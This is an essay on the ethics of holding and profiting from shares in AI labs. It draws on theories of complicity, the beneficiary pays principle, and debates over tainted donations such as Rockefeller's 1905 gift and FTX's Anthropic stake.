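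Smith rejects the idea that shareholders take part in companies. Many own shares through an index fund or a pension manager they didn't choose, and Singapore requires its citizens to put part of their pay into a state investment fund. Others buy shares to spread their risks or to follow a price trend. She guesses that fewer than a quarter of investors study a company's plans. In her view, shareholders knowingly take part in the stock market rather than in companies, so they are answerable only for what they gain from a company's wrongs. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, shareholders who had profited from the banks' wrongdoing would have owed taxpayers at most the amount of those profits.

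This works well for the index-fund holder who doesn't know she owns part of Anthropic, but badly for the saver who reads about the dangers of AI and buys Anthropic's shares because he has decided it will win the race. He has studied the company's plans and is counting on their success. Smith's alternative is also a rather odd account of complicity. By her own description, the stock market exists to let people buy and sell shares easily, and there is nothing wrong with joining in that, so her shareholders seem to owe what they gained only because they gained it.

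### What the investor intends

In *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets*, Mildenberger (2019) imagines four investors in a company that dumps nuclear waste at sea. The first wants the waste in the sea. The second would rather it weren't there, but supports the dumping because it raises his dividend. The third only foresees that his money will help, and the fourth is unaware that it will. Most legal systems require an accomplice to have a state of mind like the first or second investor's, though some would also convict the third. Mildenberger thinks moral judgements of investors should make similar distinctions.

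Hardly anyone buys AI shares because they want a catastrophe. A shareholder who urges a lab to cut safety testing to launch sooner resembles the investor who supports the dumping for his dividend. Most shareholders who worry about AI risk look more like the investor who only foresees that he will help with the dumping, and some would deny foreseeing that they help at all.

Bad intentions can count against an investor even when no harm follows. Mildenberger describes a large fund that, hoping for huge dividends, buys into a respectable technology company to encourage its plan to make weapons. The company drops the plan, so the fund never profits from weapons, but its investment still doesn't seem morally clean.

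Mildenberger counts an investment as ethical in a positive sense only if the investor aims, in one act, at both a return for himself and some good that the investment will do, and is prepared to trade one off against the other. Buying ordinary shares and later donating the proceeds does not qualify, because these are two acts and only the donation promises any moral credit. Moskovitz defends the investment itself, saying he made it to promote safety. Tallinn's defence is about how he spends the proceeds, so on Mildenberger's view the credit belongs to the spending, and the purchase needs a separate defence.

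A claim like Moskovitz's still has to be realistic. Mildenberger considers a man who buys tobacco shares because he wants to help cure lung cancer, but who is mistaken about what his money will do. An investor who meant to make a lab safer needs some evidence that his money, or the access that came with it, could do that.

### Votes, wages and hopes

Alphabet, which owns the lab Google DeepMind, has a publicly traded class of shares that carry no vote. Such shares are a problem for Sandbu and Langtry, who both rely partly on shareholders' power to elect the board. Langtry compares shareholders to the judges of a high court, whose rulings carry the authority of the whole court, including the judges who dissented. On this comparison, a shareholder without a vote isn't on the court. Sandbu could reply that a non-voting shareholder has still taken a place in the arrangement that the founders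 set up. Some reply like this is needed, because it can't be right that investors avoid complicity just by picking the class of shares that gives them the least say.

The other accounts handle non-voting shares more easily. Kutz would ask whether the holder knowingly takes part, and Lepora and Goodin would ask how much she contributes. A vote she would never use makes no difference to either question, or to her gains, which are all that Smith would ask her to answer for. Kolers's activist, however, needs some leverage, so she would find non-voting shares harder to justify.

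An employee's work usually matters more to her complicity than her shares do. Kutz would say that she takes part in what the lab does even if she only cares about her salary. Katz applies Kutz's theory and finds that every employee bears some responsibility for the foreseeable wrongs of their joint project. Lepora and Goodin would distinguish between employees. A researcher who helps plan and run the training of a dangerous model may be one of the wrongdoers, which is worse than being their accomplice, while a cook in the canteen contributes very little.

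Sandbu and Langtry were writing about owners, and their arguments give strange results for employees. A researcher who holds only options or restricted stock units is not yet a shareholder, so the lab doesn't act on her behalf in their sense. When she receives her shares, she becomes complicit in a new way, although her work is the same and it is hard to believe that much has changed. Kolers's exception might cover an employee who uses her position to push for caution, if pressure from an employee counts as much as pressure at a shareholders' meeting.

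The accounts disagree most clearly about people who leave, such as Coxon with his OpenAI equity. Lepora and Goodin would care mainly about the work he did there, which he can't undo, and would think that keeping the equity contributes very little to the company's wrong. If the equity consisted of shares, Sandbu and Langtry would have to say that OpenAI kept acting on his behalf until he sold them. Selling might well ease his conscience, but somebody else would then own the shares, and OpenAI would have the same money and models.

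The last difficult case is the investor who hopes the company will fail, as a mission hedger may. He is like a homeowner with fire insurance, who collects if the house burns down but very much hopes it won't. However, buying a lab's shares might make the lab slightly more likely to succeed, whereas buying insurance doesn't make a fire more likely.

Langtry would give him no credit for his hopes, because they don't change what he has committed himself to. Sandbu would presumably agree, since Peter can't disown the holiday by hoping for rain. Lepora and Goodin would blame him less than they would blame an enthusiast, but they would still blame him. Kutz's answer depends on how the investor sees himself. Someone who buys a single share to heckle the directors at the annual meeting isn't doing his part in the company's project, and Kolers would probably approve of him. The hedger is harder to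 place, because he wants nothing to do with the project but has arranged to be paid if it succeeds. Smith would ask nothing of him if the lab fails, since he will have gained nothing. If the lab succeeds by doing wrong, Smith would hold him answerable for his gains, which he had planned to give away.

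## Benefiting from harm one did not cause

Smith would hold shareholders accountable for what they gain from a company's wrongs, and philosophers writing about other subjects have reached similar conclusions. Under the beneficiary pays principle, someone who gains from a wrong, even innocently, can owe its victims something. People sometimes owe money for things they aren't responsible for, so the principle could apply to investors even if Sandbu is right that profiting from a wrong doesn't make them responsible for it.

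### Owing without being at fault

Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four farmers, A, B, C and D, on an island where each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others work five hours a day and grow 200 each. D then tries to steal her neighbours' water by diverting an underground river, but accidentally sends it to B's land. B harvests 400 kilos for no extra work, and C and D harvest nothing. D kills herself, and C will die unless somebody gives her 200 kilos. A has the most to spare, but Butt thinks B has the duty to help, because B's surplus came from the same act that ruined C's harvest.

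Butt's reason is that people who condemn a wrong should want to undo its effects. Without the wrong, the beneficiary wouldn't have her gain, so she can't seriously regret the wrong while insisting on keeping the gain. "The refusal undermines the condemnation", he writes. Butt's later paper *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* gives the example of someone who tells a neighbour how sorry he is that a bully threw the neighbour's ball over the fence, but won't give it back. This argument applies to shareholders who have called the AI race reckless, but not to those who see nothing wrong with it.

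The philosopher Robert Fullinwider rejected the principle with an example. While he is on holiday, his neighbour's enemy swaps the instructions for some workmen, who pave Fullinwider's driveway at the neighbour's expense. Fullinwider thought repaying the neighbour would be generous but not a duty, because he never asked for the work. Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because paying the full bill would be unfair. If the job cost £500 and Fullinwider would happily have paid £200 for it, he can give the neighbour £200 and be no worse off than before. Butt concludes that a beneficiary owes at most what she gained, and may owe nothing if the wrongdoer can pay.

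Fullinwider's defence of involuntary beneficiaries doesn't cover most shareholders, because they chose to buy their shares. Fullinwider suspected that people who benefit knowingly and voluntarily are "less than innocent". Shareholders also can't say that they preferred what they had before, since their gain comes in money.

Butt's limit could still greatly reduce what they owe. Suppose a saver's $1,000 of shares in a reckless lab grow to $2,000, but would have grown to only $1,400 if the lab had taken proper care. Only $600 of her gain comes from the recklessness, so that is the most she could owe. If it is wrong to build such AI at all, she could owe her whole $1,000 gain. Nobody can calculate these figures with any confidence, and Butt admits that it is difficult to compare the actual world with one without the wrong.

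### When the gain can't go back

Goodin and Barry's *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* describes a man of fifty who discovers from his dead father's papers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. The applicant who should have had the place became a mechanic, was in and out of jail, and had a fairly miserable life. The son can't return his education, so Goodin and Barry think he should pay the other man what it was worth to him.

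They then suppose that a fire has destroyed the waiting list, so the son knows only that one of 1,000 rejected applicants should have had his place. They argue that he still has to give up the gain, even though he can't tell whom to pay. In another version, ten students get in through bribes and only one deserving applicant loses out. All ten should give up their gains, which would total far more than the victim lost. The surplus might pay for better defences against bribery in the admissions office.

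Goodin and Barry therefore think people should give up such gains even when doing so isn't necessary to compensate anyone. Goodin took a similar approach to old injustices in *Disgorging the fruits of historical wrongdoing* (2013), partly because giving up the gains remains feasible when other responses are not.

Barry later defended a narrower view with Wiens in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. They argue that an innocent beneficiary owes the victim something only if keeping the gain prolongs the harm. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, she prolongs the harm to John by keeping it. If Bill instead sells the car, gives Susan the money and later compensates John in full, she owes John nothing, although she is still better off because of the theft. They apply the same idea to unfair institutions. If a law firm holds women back, the men it promotes owe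 something to the women, even if no particular woman had a right to any of the jobs.

This view implies fairly clearly that if the settlement properly compensates the authors whose books Anthropic pirated, the shareholders owe them nothing more, even if the books made the models better and the shares more valuable.

The risk of catastrophe is harder to assess. If Oberdiek is right that an unjustifiable risk wrongs people as soon as it is imposed, a reckless lab is violating everyone's claim not to be exposed to such a risk, and its shareholders sustain that wrong while they keep the profits and do nothing about it. Barry and Wiens would accept either compensation or work to reform the practice, so shareholders could meet their obligation by campaigning for regulation. If Thomson is right that people have no right against risk itself, the lab may not be violating any such claim, and its shareholders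 would then not be sustaining a wrong of this kind.

Barry and Wiens are strict with people who know about the wrong before they benefit. They think a man who learns that he is about to be promoted because of discrimination should refuse, even if refusing significantly harms his career and another man will get the job instead. An investor concerned about AI risk also knows in advance, and usually gives up much less by refusing. If the lab's profits violate people's claims, then on this view he can't excuse his investment by saying that someone else would have bought the equity.

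### Why the beneficiary in particular?

Suppose a driver deliberately runs over the best candidate for a job so that his friend Peter will get it. Six months later he confesses to Peter, then dies with no money. Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, is inclined to think that Peter owes the victim more than other people do, but can't find a good argument for it. He argues that if regretting a wrong commits people to repairing the damage, as Butt says, it commits everyone able to help, including rich strangers who gained nothing. He objects to Barry and Wiens on similar grounds, since a stranger who could end the victim's hardship and doesn't is also letting it continue.

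Defenders of the principle have to show that it matters whether the gain and the loss have what Duus-Otterström calls a "common source". The duty to return stolen property doesn't support them because, as Lindstad points out, it doesn't depend on anyone's benefiting. If Susan has a car that was stolen from John, she has to return it because it belongs to him, and she would have to return it even if she hated driving it.

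His objection is strong, but it wouldn't excuse wealthy shareholders from helping. If everyone who can afford to reduce the danger from AI should help, that includes people with AI fortunes, who can afford it better than almost anybody. The objection does, however, undermine the idea that they owe more than equally rich people who made their money from, say, supermarkets.

Defenders of the principle also have to decide which gains come from a wrong. Goodin and Barry imagine someone who ducks into a bar to escape the smoke after a terrorist has flown a plane into a building, and meets a future business partner there. He wouldn't have made his fortune without the attack, but they don't think he has to give it up, because nothing taken from the victims passed to him. A lab's shareholders are much closer to any wrong the lab commits than he was to the attack, but so are the companies that sell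 the lab chips and electricity, and perhaps the San Francisco landlords who charge its engineers high rents. It is hard to see why the principle should apply to the shareholders and to none of these others.

### People who oppose what they profit from

In the 2005 film *Thank You for Smoking*, tobacco spokesman Nick Naylor appears on television with an anti-smoking campaigner, Ron Goode, and a 15-year-old boy who has cancer. Naylor accuses Goode of wanting boys like him to die so that the budget of Goode's organisation will go up. The accusation is outrageous, but campaigns like Goode's do raise money because of the deaths they try to prevent.

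In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner uses the scene to introduce the puzzle that the people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes the ones who most oppose it. He also mentions news organisations that attract readers by criticising an unjust president, and a director whose film about hunting terrorists becomes a hit after a real attack. Most people think Goode, the journalists and the director can keep their money. AI safety charities are in much the same position, since an alarming incident at a lab probably brings in donations, and nobody thinks they should return the money.

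Unterreiner argues that existing theories can't explain both why Goode may keep his salary and why profiting from injustice is often wrong. The beneficiary pays principle, as he understands it, is about compensating victims. He imagines a regime that wipes out an entire people, melts their belongings into gold and gives the gold to its supporters. No victims survive to compensate, so the principle gives no clear reason why the supporters shouldn't buy swimming pools with it. (Goodin and Barry's version does give one.)

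The philosopher Tom Parr suggests that a gain is tainted when the wrongdoer meant the recipient to have it, because keeping it completes the wrongdoer's plan. This fits shareholders fairly well, since companies do intend them to profit. Unterreiner thinks the theory excuses too many other people, such as a crooked lawyer who embezzles the fortune a retired mob boss left in trust for his granddaughter. It would be strange if ruining the boss's plan gave the lawyer a better claim to the money than the granddaughter had.

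Avia Pasternak is stricter, holding that people who choose to benefit from a wrong when they could have refused may owe its victims more than they gained. Unterreiner agrees about many cases, such as a company that knowingly buys from a factory that abuses its workers. But Goode also chose his job and could have worked for an insurer instead, and it would be odd to make him pay a penalty on top of giving up his salary.

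Unterreiner's solution is that the duty depends on why someone acquires the gain and how he uses it. He imagines a second Goode, whose diary celebrates each rise in teenage deaths because it will bring him a raise and a spring break in Cancun. This Goode hopes Philip Morris won't go bankrupt, so that the public stays frightened. Both Goodes freely chose the same work, and it has the same results. Unterreiner thinks only the second has done wrong and owes something, because he set out to enrich himself from the injustice.

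Unterreiner explains the difference using the doctrine of double effect, which says that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. A pilot who bombs an arms depot, knowing that 100 civilians nearby will die, may be acting permissibly, but a pilot who kills 100 civilians to spread terror is not.

Unterreiner holds that the wrong is using the gain for personal enjoyment, not acquiring it. If the lawyer had given the mob's money to an anti-corruption charity, or even to an unrelated good cause, he couldn't be condemned just for seeking it out, though he would still be a thief. Unterreiner admits that he can't say exactly which causes are good enough. A music charity at the lawyer's children's school is a doubtful case.

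### Buying the gain on purpose

Goode's excuse is harder for a shareholder to use, because Goode's salary is a by-product of fighting tobacco, whereas most people buy shares to make money. Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, argue that even people who can't avoid benefiting from wrongdoing act wrongly if they form and act on certain intentions to profit from it. Someone who could easily have avoided the benefit presumably has less of an excuse.

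Still, intending to profit from a company is different from intending to profit from its wrongs. A saver who buys AI shares for her retirement might be just as happy to make the same money from a careful lab, whereas the second Goode needs the deaths to continue. The saver's position is worse if she picked this lab because she expects cutting corners to help it win the race. She is then counting on the recklessness and can't use Unterreiner's excuse.

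The mission hedger also buys on purpose, but he means to give the money away. The two parts of Unterreiner's proposal seem to conflict in his case. He doesn't break the rule against personal enrichment, but Unterreiner's version of double effect also requires that the bad effect not be the means to the good one. A newspaper doesn't need extra profits to criticise a president, whereas the hedger's safety grants come directly out of his profits from a race he thinks is wrong. If those profits are the bad effect, he fails this requirement, because he uses them to bring about the good one.

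I expect Unterreiner would clear him anyway, since Unterreiner clears the lawyer who donates the mob's money, and that lawyer also does good with a tainted gain. This suggests that the verdict depends mostly on the rule about personal use. So buying on purpose doesn't defeat the excuse by itself, though it usually does when the buyer is buying for himself. Giving the money away may not settle everything the holder owes.

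In practice, outsiders cannot directly observe a shareholder's intentions. Shareholders who give up control of their gains early, as Moskovitz and Tuna did by moving their stake into a nonprofit, provide better evidence of their intentions than those who promise to be generous later.

### Paying before the harm happens

In nearly all of these examples the wrong has already happened, but with AI the gain may come first. An investor could sell his shares in 2027 and spend the money years before the lab causes a catastrophe, if it ever does. Extinction would leave nobody to repay, and Barry and Wiens don't address what a beneficiary should do when the victims are gone.

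A principle that requires investors to pay compensation only once there are victims would therefore have an absurd result. People who profited from a small accident would have to pay, but people who profited from the risk of extinction never would, because no harm would have happened before the extinction and nobody would be left after it.

American coal companies have to provide a bond before they start digging, so that there is money to restore the land even if they go bankrupt. Likewise, anyone who can see that he may come to owe a debt he won't be able to pay should provide for it while he can. Money in a bond is useless after extinction, so here that means spending on prevention. Goodin and Barry already suggest using surplus gains to prevent future bribery. Prevention also suits the AI case better than the Harvard case, because everyone alive is a potential victim and stands to benefit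 if the risk falls.

Goodin and Barry suggest that when the facts are uncertain, people could pay in proportion to the probability of wrongdoing. If the son's education was worth $100,000 and he thinks there is a 30% chance that his father bribed someone, he could give up $30,000. They add that people who want to err on the side of justice might give up all of it. By the same method, a saver who made $600 from a lab's possible recklessness and thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is acting wrongly would owe $180.

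She may also doubt that the catastrophe will happen. If imposing the risk already wrongs people, that doubt doesn't reduce her debt. If only actual harm counts, and she puts the chance of harm at 10%, she owes $18. The disagreement between Oberdiek and Thomson about risk could change what a shareholder owes by a factor of ten.

A shareholder's gain is also reduced by her own risk of dying. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard an extra 1% risk of death is a loss of at least $100,000. The saver who made $600 has therefore lost far more than she gained from the lab's recklessness. Butt says that nobody should have to pay so much that she ends up worse off than if the wrong hadn't happened, so on his view the saver owes nothing. An Anthropic founder has probably still gained overall, at least in money. It seems about right to me that the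 principle would require little of people with a few shares in a pension fund and a lot of those who made fortunes.

These large holders have a fairly strong reason to spend on prevention now if they believe the lab is doing wrong, though not necessarily to spend everything on it. A smaller disaster would leave survivors who need compensation, and the lab might not be able to pay them. Money set aside for those survivors shouldn't be held in the lab's shares, which would probably collapse after the disaster.

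### Bets that pay out when things go badly

In the 1980s and 1990s, some Americans dying of AIDS sold their life-insurance policies to investors. A man with a $100,000 policy might get $50,000 for his medical bills, and the investor would take over the premiums and collect the $100,000 when the man died. The investor doubled his money if the man died within a year, but made about 7% a year, before subtracting the premiums, if the man lived for ten. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), accepted that the patients often needed the cash. But he was troubled that the investors had a financial interest in strangers dying soon, which he thought could coarsen people even if they never harmed anyone.

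Ordinary insurance also pays out when something bad happens. In eighteenth-century Britain, gamblers bought policies on the lives of public figures they had no connection with, until Parliament banned the practice in 1774. Since then, a buyer has needed a genuine interest in the life he insures. A homeowner whose $300,000 house is insured for $300,000 is no better off after a fire, but if it were insured for $900,000, she would gain from a fire and might start hoping for one.

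A mission hedger can pass a similar test. A foundation that hedges with AI shares should still prefer AI progress to stall, because it exists to prevent a catastrophe and extra money only partly makes up for extra danger. If its trustees could stop the AI race by making their shares worthless, they should do it at once, and if they would hesitate, they are no longer just hedging.

AI shares also differ from the AIDS patients' policies, which paid investors only when a patient died. A lab's shares can rise because its products are useful, and they will be worth nothing to anyone after extinction. A worried shareholder therefore stands to gain from rapid progress, which he believes makes a catastrophe more likely, but not from the catastrophe itself.

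People can gain from something without wanting it to happen. Undertakers make their living from death, but most don't want their neighbours to die. The two Goodes have the same income but hope for opposite things. But Sandel worried partly that a financial stake can change what people hope for, and a shareholder who follows the price every day may find himself pleased when the lab announces a faster model. Giving the shares to a charity removes the personal profit, although the charity's staff may still enjoy a bigger budget.

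In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market where traders could bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations and terrorist attacks, because the prices might help predict them. Senators called the idea grotesque, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Sandel accepted that such a market might be justified if it saved lives, but he thought people should keep finding it repugnant. A mission hedger could reasonably take the same attitude toward his own investments.

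The stake is most worrying when its holder can affect the outcome. A homeowner with too much insurance can start a fire, and a terrorist could have bet on his own attack. Unlike a saver with a few shares, an engineer who has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release can speed up AI development, and her shares may go up if she approves it.

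## Tainted money and who may accept it

Suppose that engineer sells $1 million of her shares and offers the money to a charity that works on AI safety. Some of the charity's staff want to refuse because they think the money is tainted, by which they could mean any of four things:

- The lab made the money wrongly, so it isn't properly hers to give.
- She is a bad person, and decent organisations shouldn't deal with her.
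- Accepting the money would improve her reputation, or the lab's.
- Accepting it would change the charity.

The right response depends on what critics mean by calling the engineer's money tainted. If the money belongs to somebody else, the charity should help to return it, however admirable the engineer is. If the worry is about her reputation, she could give anonymously. But the charity could still go easy on her lab if the charity's director knows who sent the money.

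### Rockefeller's $100,000

In the spring of 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran the overseas missions of America's Congregational churches, announced a gift of $100,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. Its magazine, The Missionary Herald (1905), reported the news with "joyful surprise" and explained that nearly all the money would go to schools and colleges in Asia, Turkey and Bulgaria. The surprise was a little odd, because the Board had been asking Rockefeller for the money for at least two years, as Conley (1969) recounts in *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?*

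Few people doubted that Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, had behaved badly. According to The Conversation's *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money is a reminder*, the company moved its freight to railroads Rockefeller secretly controlled, ruining competing railroads and putting their employees out of work. Within days of the announcement, dozens of Congregational ministers denounced the Board for taking the gift (Libson, 2016, *Faith in Money*). Their leader was Washington Gladden, a pastor in Columbus, Ohio, who had spent decades criticising big corporations.

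Gladden combined several objections. He argued that the money didn't rightfully belong to Rockefeller, and that Rockefeller had taught "the other plunderers most of what they knew". He thought the churches couldn't decently take Rockefeller's money and condemn him at the same time. He also thought no gift could make up for "the lowering of ideals and the blurring of consciences" that accepting it would require.

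The Board's defenders had several answers. A subcommittee declared that the Board wasn't responsible for anything that happened before it received a gift. Graham Taylor, a Chicago minister, said a gift was separable from its giver. The Outlook, a religious newspaper, warned that rich people would stop giving if churches investigated their lives. An anonymous letter writer argued that the missions should have the money because Rockefeller might otherwise use it for something worse.

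The letter writer's argument is probably the best of these, and charities still rely on it. It works against the complaint that Rockefeller was a bad man, since refusing his money would only leave him with more of it. It doesn't work if the money belonged to the people he had ruined. Someone who finds a stolen wallet can't justify giving the cash to an orphanage by saying the thief would have spent it on drink. The argument also doesn't address Gladden's worry about consciences, because a charity can do a lot of good with the money and still become timid from taking it.

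The Board also handled the affair badly. Conley found that it accepted the money on 14 February but announced it only on 18 March, after spending about half. It then let people believe for several weeks that Rockefeller had volunteered the gift. When it came out that the Board had asked for the money, Gladden had a stronger case, and he asked the Board to stop soliciting money from people who had made it by "methods morally indefensible or socially injurious".

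Gladden lost anyway. Of the 189 members who had told the Board their views, 164 wanted to keep the gift and 25 wanted to return it. At the annual meeting in Seattle that September, members applauded his speech but set aside both his motion and a rival one. G. Henry Whitcomb, one of his opponents, left the hall saying "We will hear no more about it", according to *Applauded, but Voted Down* (1905). But the Board later reached a quiet understanding not to take money from anyone so controversial again.

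George Bernard Shaw took the Board's side in *Major Barbara*, which opened in London two months after the Seattle meeting. Barbara, an officer in the Salvation Army, resigns when the Army accepts money from a whisky distiller and from her own father, who makes weapons. Shaw defended the Army in a preface he added in 1907, because he thought all money passes through dirty hands and nobody can pick out a clean portion. The Roman emperor Vespasian supposedly made a similar point when he said "money does not stink", a remark that Adam, in *Universities Grapple with Donor Behavior*, traces to the emperor's tax on the sale of urine.

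Shaw was right that money isn't tainted by its source. A coal merchant who cheats customers on weight also puts money in the collection plate, and no church could audit everyone in the congregation. But a charity also has relationships with its donors. It thanks them, names buildings after them and hopes they'll give again next year, and it can choose which donors to treat this way.

### Sorting the donors

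Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted of sex crimes in 2008, gave $850,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Staff at its Media Lab hid where the money came from, and one wrote in an email, "Jeffrey money, needs to be anonymous". The lab's director, Joi Ito, resigned after the story broke in 2019. His friend Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, responded with a scheme, summarised in Philanthropy Daily, for deciding which gifts a university should take.

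Lessig divided donors into four groups. The first, such as Tom Hanks and Taylor Swift, got rich by doing nothing but good. The second, such as Google and Facebook, may do good or harm. The third, such as Epstein, are criminals whose wealth doesn't come from their crimes. The fourth made their money from something clearly harmful, and Lessig would always refuse them. His examples of the fourth group were the foundation of the tobacco company RJ Reynolds, the Sackler family, whose company sold opioid painkillers, and the Koch family, whom he blamed for the lack of American climate legislation.

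Lessig once thought a university could take money from a criminal like Epstein if it kept the donation secret, because the donor then couldn't use the gift to buy respectability. He later rejected this view, writing in *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)* that taking Epstein's money was a mistake "even if anonymous", because secrets get out and people at the Media Lab were bound to be hurt when they learned who had been paying for their work.

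The writer for Philanthropy Daily objected to Lessig's last group. He pointed out that the Reynolds foundation mostly supports schools and local charities in North Carolina, and wondered what the people it helps would make of Lessig's advice. He also thought Lessig's real objection was to the Kochs' politics. This second criticism is fair, and it would apply to AI too. Someone who accepts Anthropic's account of itself as a careful developer would put it with Google, while someone who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* might well put it with the tobacco companies. A charity that uses Lessig's scheme therefore still has to decide what it thinks of the lab. AI safety charities have often decided already, and one whose own reports call the lab reckless will find it hard to explain why the lab's money counts as harmless.

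The writer agreed that organisations should have a written policy before the money arrives. MIT had considered drafts of such a policy since 2012 without adopting any.

### Why mixed motives annoy people

Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million in nine years for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research. Then people found out that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. The outcry put the company out of business, and by his account one of its annual fund-raisers fell from $71 million to $11 million. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) suspected that people judge good deeds that benefit the doer more harshly than selfish acts that help nobody else.

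In one experiment with 162 adults, some participants read about a man who volunteers at a homeless shelter only because he wants to date a woman who works there. Others read the same story set in a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, participants rated the man at the shelter 4.75 and the man at the coffee shop 5.62. A third group read both stories, rated the two men about equally moral and thought the shelter work did more good. People seem to drop their harsher judgement of the man at the shelter when they can compare the two cases, which is a reason to doubt that they would hold it on reflection.

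The same attitude can cost a charity money. In another experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a fund-raiser and could choose between one who took a percentage and one who charged a small flat fee but might raise less. Those who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average to avoid the one who took a percentage, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a company that needed investors.

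Newman and Cain attribute this to what people compare the deed with. Participants rated the owner of a chain of stores 5.70 when he gave millions to charity for the publicity, and 6.34 when he spent the same money on advertising. Presumably the gift made them think of a purer gift, whereas the advertising didn't make them think of charity at all. When the researchers pointed out in each case that he could have done the other, the order reversed, with 6.53 for the gift and 5.49 for the advertising.

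Their last experiment had a less striking result than the title suggests. It used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits on certain products to fight disease. People who were told that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than people who heard nothing about the campaign, but rated it no less moral.

The main result has held up well. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments about the store owner and the fund-raiser with 501 Americans. The store owner scored 5.28 when he gave to a hospital and 6.76 when he bought advertising, a bigger gap than in the original. Participants also thought he was more deceptive when he gave. The researchers excluded 149 people from the fund-raiser experiment, most of whom had failed a comprehension question, but the moral ratings still differed with them included.

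Deception may explain the effect. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) argues that people reserve praise for good deeds that involve sacrifice, and resent anyone who seems to claim praise without making one. Hafenbrädl tested this by giving 798 people the shelter story again. When the man kept his motive secret, he scored 4.63 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop. When he told the woman at his interview that he was only there because he wanted to date her, he scored 5.07 and 5.09.

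None of these experiments involved AI or investors, and findings about a man with a crush may not apply to a founder with $20 billion. Still, they suggest that someone who makes a fortune from AI shares and says he did it for safety will attract more anger than a hedge fund that bought the same shares for the money. That anger may be evidence that he is claiming too much credit, but it isn't evidence that he did anything worse than the hedge fund. If Hafenbrädl is right, donors would do better to say plainly that they expected to get rich and are now giving most of the money away.

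### When the money belongs to somebody else

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic before his crypto exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Prosecutors said the money came from FTX's customers, who thought it was safe in their accounts, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The managers of the bankrupt company sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to help repay customers. Most customers were due to get back what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, plus interest, but not what their coins would have been worth in 2024.

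A person could object to Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic without having any opinion about the company, because the problem was where he got the money. The problem would have been the same if he had bought farmland. Selling the shares and repaying FTX's customers was therefore the right remedy, and it would have been absurd to tell customers to refuse their savings because the money had been invested in an AI lab for two years.

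Charities that had taken grants from FTX were in a similar position. The Alignment Research Center, the safety nonprofit where METR began, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers, regardless of who legally owned it. Effective Ventures, which housed several charities, agreed to hand over about $27 million. Neither did anything wrong by accepting the grants, but the customers had a better claim to the money.

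Nobody has a claim like that on the engineer's $1 million. She earned her shares by working. Writers whose books Anthropic downloaded from pirate sites come closest, and they have a settlement. If the lab wrongs people by putting them in danger, it wrongs everyone alive, so there is no specific group to repay. Refusing the gift would leave the money with the engineer.

A shareholder may still have a duty to give up her gains and spend them on prevention. If she does, an organisation that works on prevention should be among the last to refuse her money because she made it wrongly, since it would be stopping her from paying what it thinks she owes.

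The complaint about bad character is also weak. Most Anthropic employees who plan to give are nothing like Epstein, and even the lab's harshest critics mainly accuse it of recklessness. The complaint about reputation is stronger, because Anthropic's business depends partly on people believing that it is the careful lab. A tobacco company gains a little goodwill by sponsoring an opera, but an AI lab could gain much more if respected safety groups were known to depend on its staff's donations, because those groups' opinion of the lab matters. Donors who don't want that can keep their gifts secret, but then outsiders can't take the charity's interest in the lab into account.

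### What expecting the money does

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of Anthropic's early staff and backers had ties to it. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (10 May 2026), Abraham Rowe described how the prospect of Anthropic's money was affecting the movement.

Rowe had felt something like it before. About six months before FTX collapsed, he drafted a post of concerns about Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress, which he saw as a sign that the movement's values were slipping. He regretted never publishing the post. He wrote that in those days, getting money for a project "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". In 2026 he was again hearing about a coming fortune every day. He had been offered jobs that paid far more than he needed and did no clear good, and people told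 him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence over the future by ten to a thousand times. He was leaving his job to start a small charity, which he thought was the most useful thing he could do, but he kept getting subtle signals that this was a mistake.

He distinguished Anthropic from FTX, calling Anthropic a legitimate company. He thought many of its staff were thoughtful and generous, and he expected the new funding to do good on the whole. But he criticized the people who hoped to receive it, writing that many people he knew were now spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

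Several readers agreed. Nick Laing, who works on health care in Uganda, complained that people on the forum dismiss conflicts of interest and insist on discussing only the argument itself. Ben West replied that he knew of few people whom money had corrupted. He thought those who left safety work to build more powerful models had mostly been comfortable with the idea from the start. A commenter called calebp answered that a clever person who had been corrupted would also have thoughtful reasons that were hard to dismiss, so West might be asking for evidence that nobody could produce. This seems right, but it also means that an innocent person could not clear himself of the suspicion.

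Others thought Rowe was worrying about the wrong thing. One suggested that people just disagreed with him about which work mattered most, and that it would be better to argue about particular projects than about the mood. David Denkenberger pointed out that plenty of good causes had been short of money even at the height of FTX's giving, and that probably thousands of well-qualified people still couldn't find a job in the movement. Greg Colbourn thought Anthropic was far worse than FTX because it endangers everyone, and he urged its employees to quit without waiting for the listing. He wrote, "There's not much point in having millions to donate if we're all dead." He was objecting to how the lab makes its money, a question Rowe had deliberately set aside.

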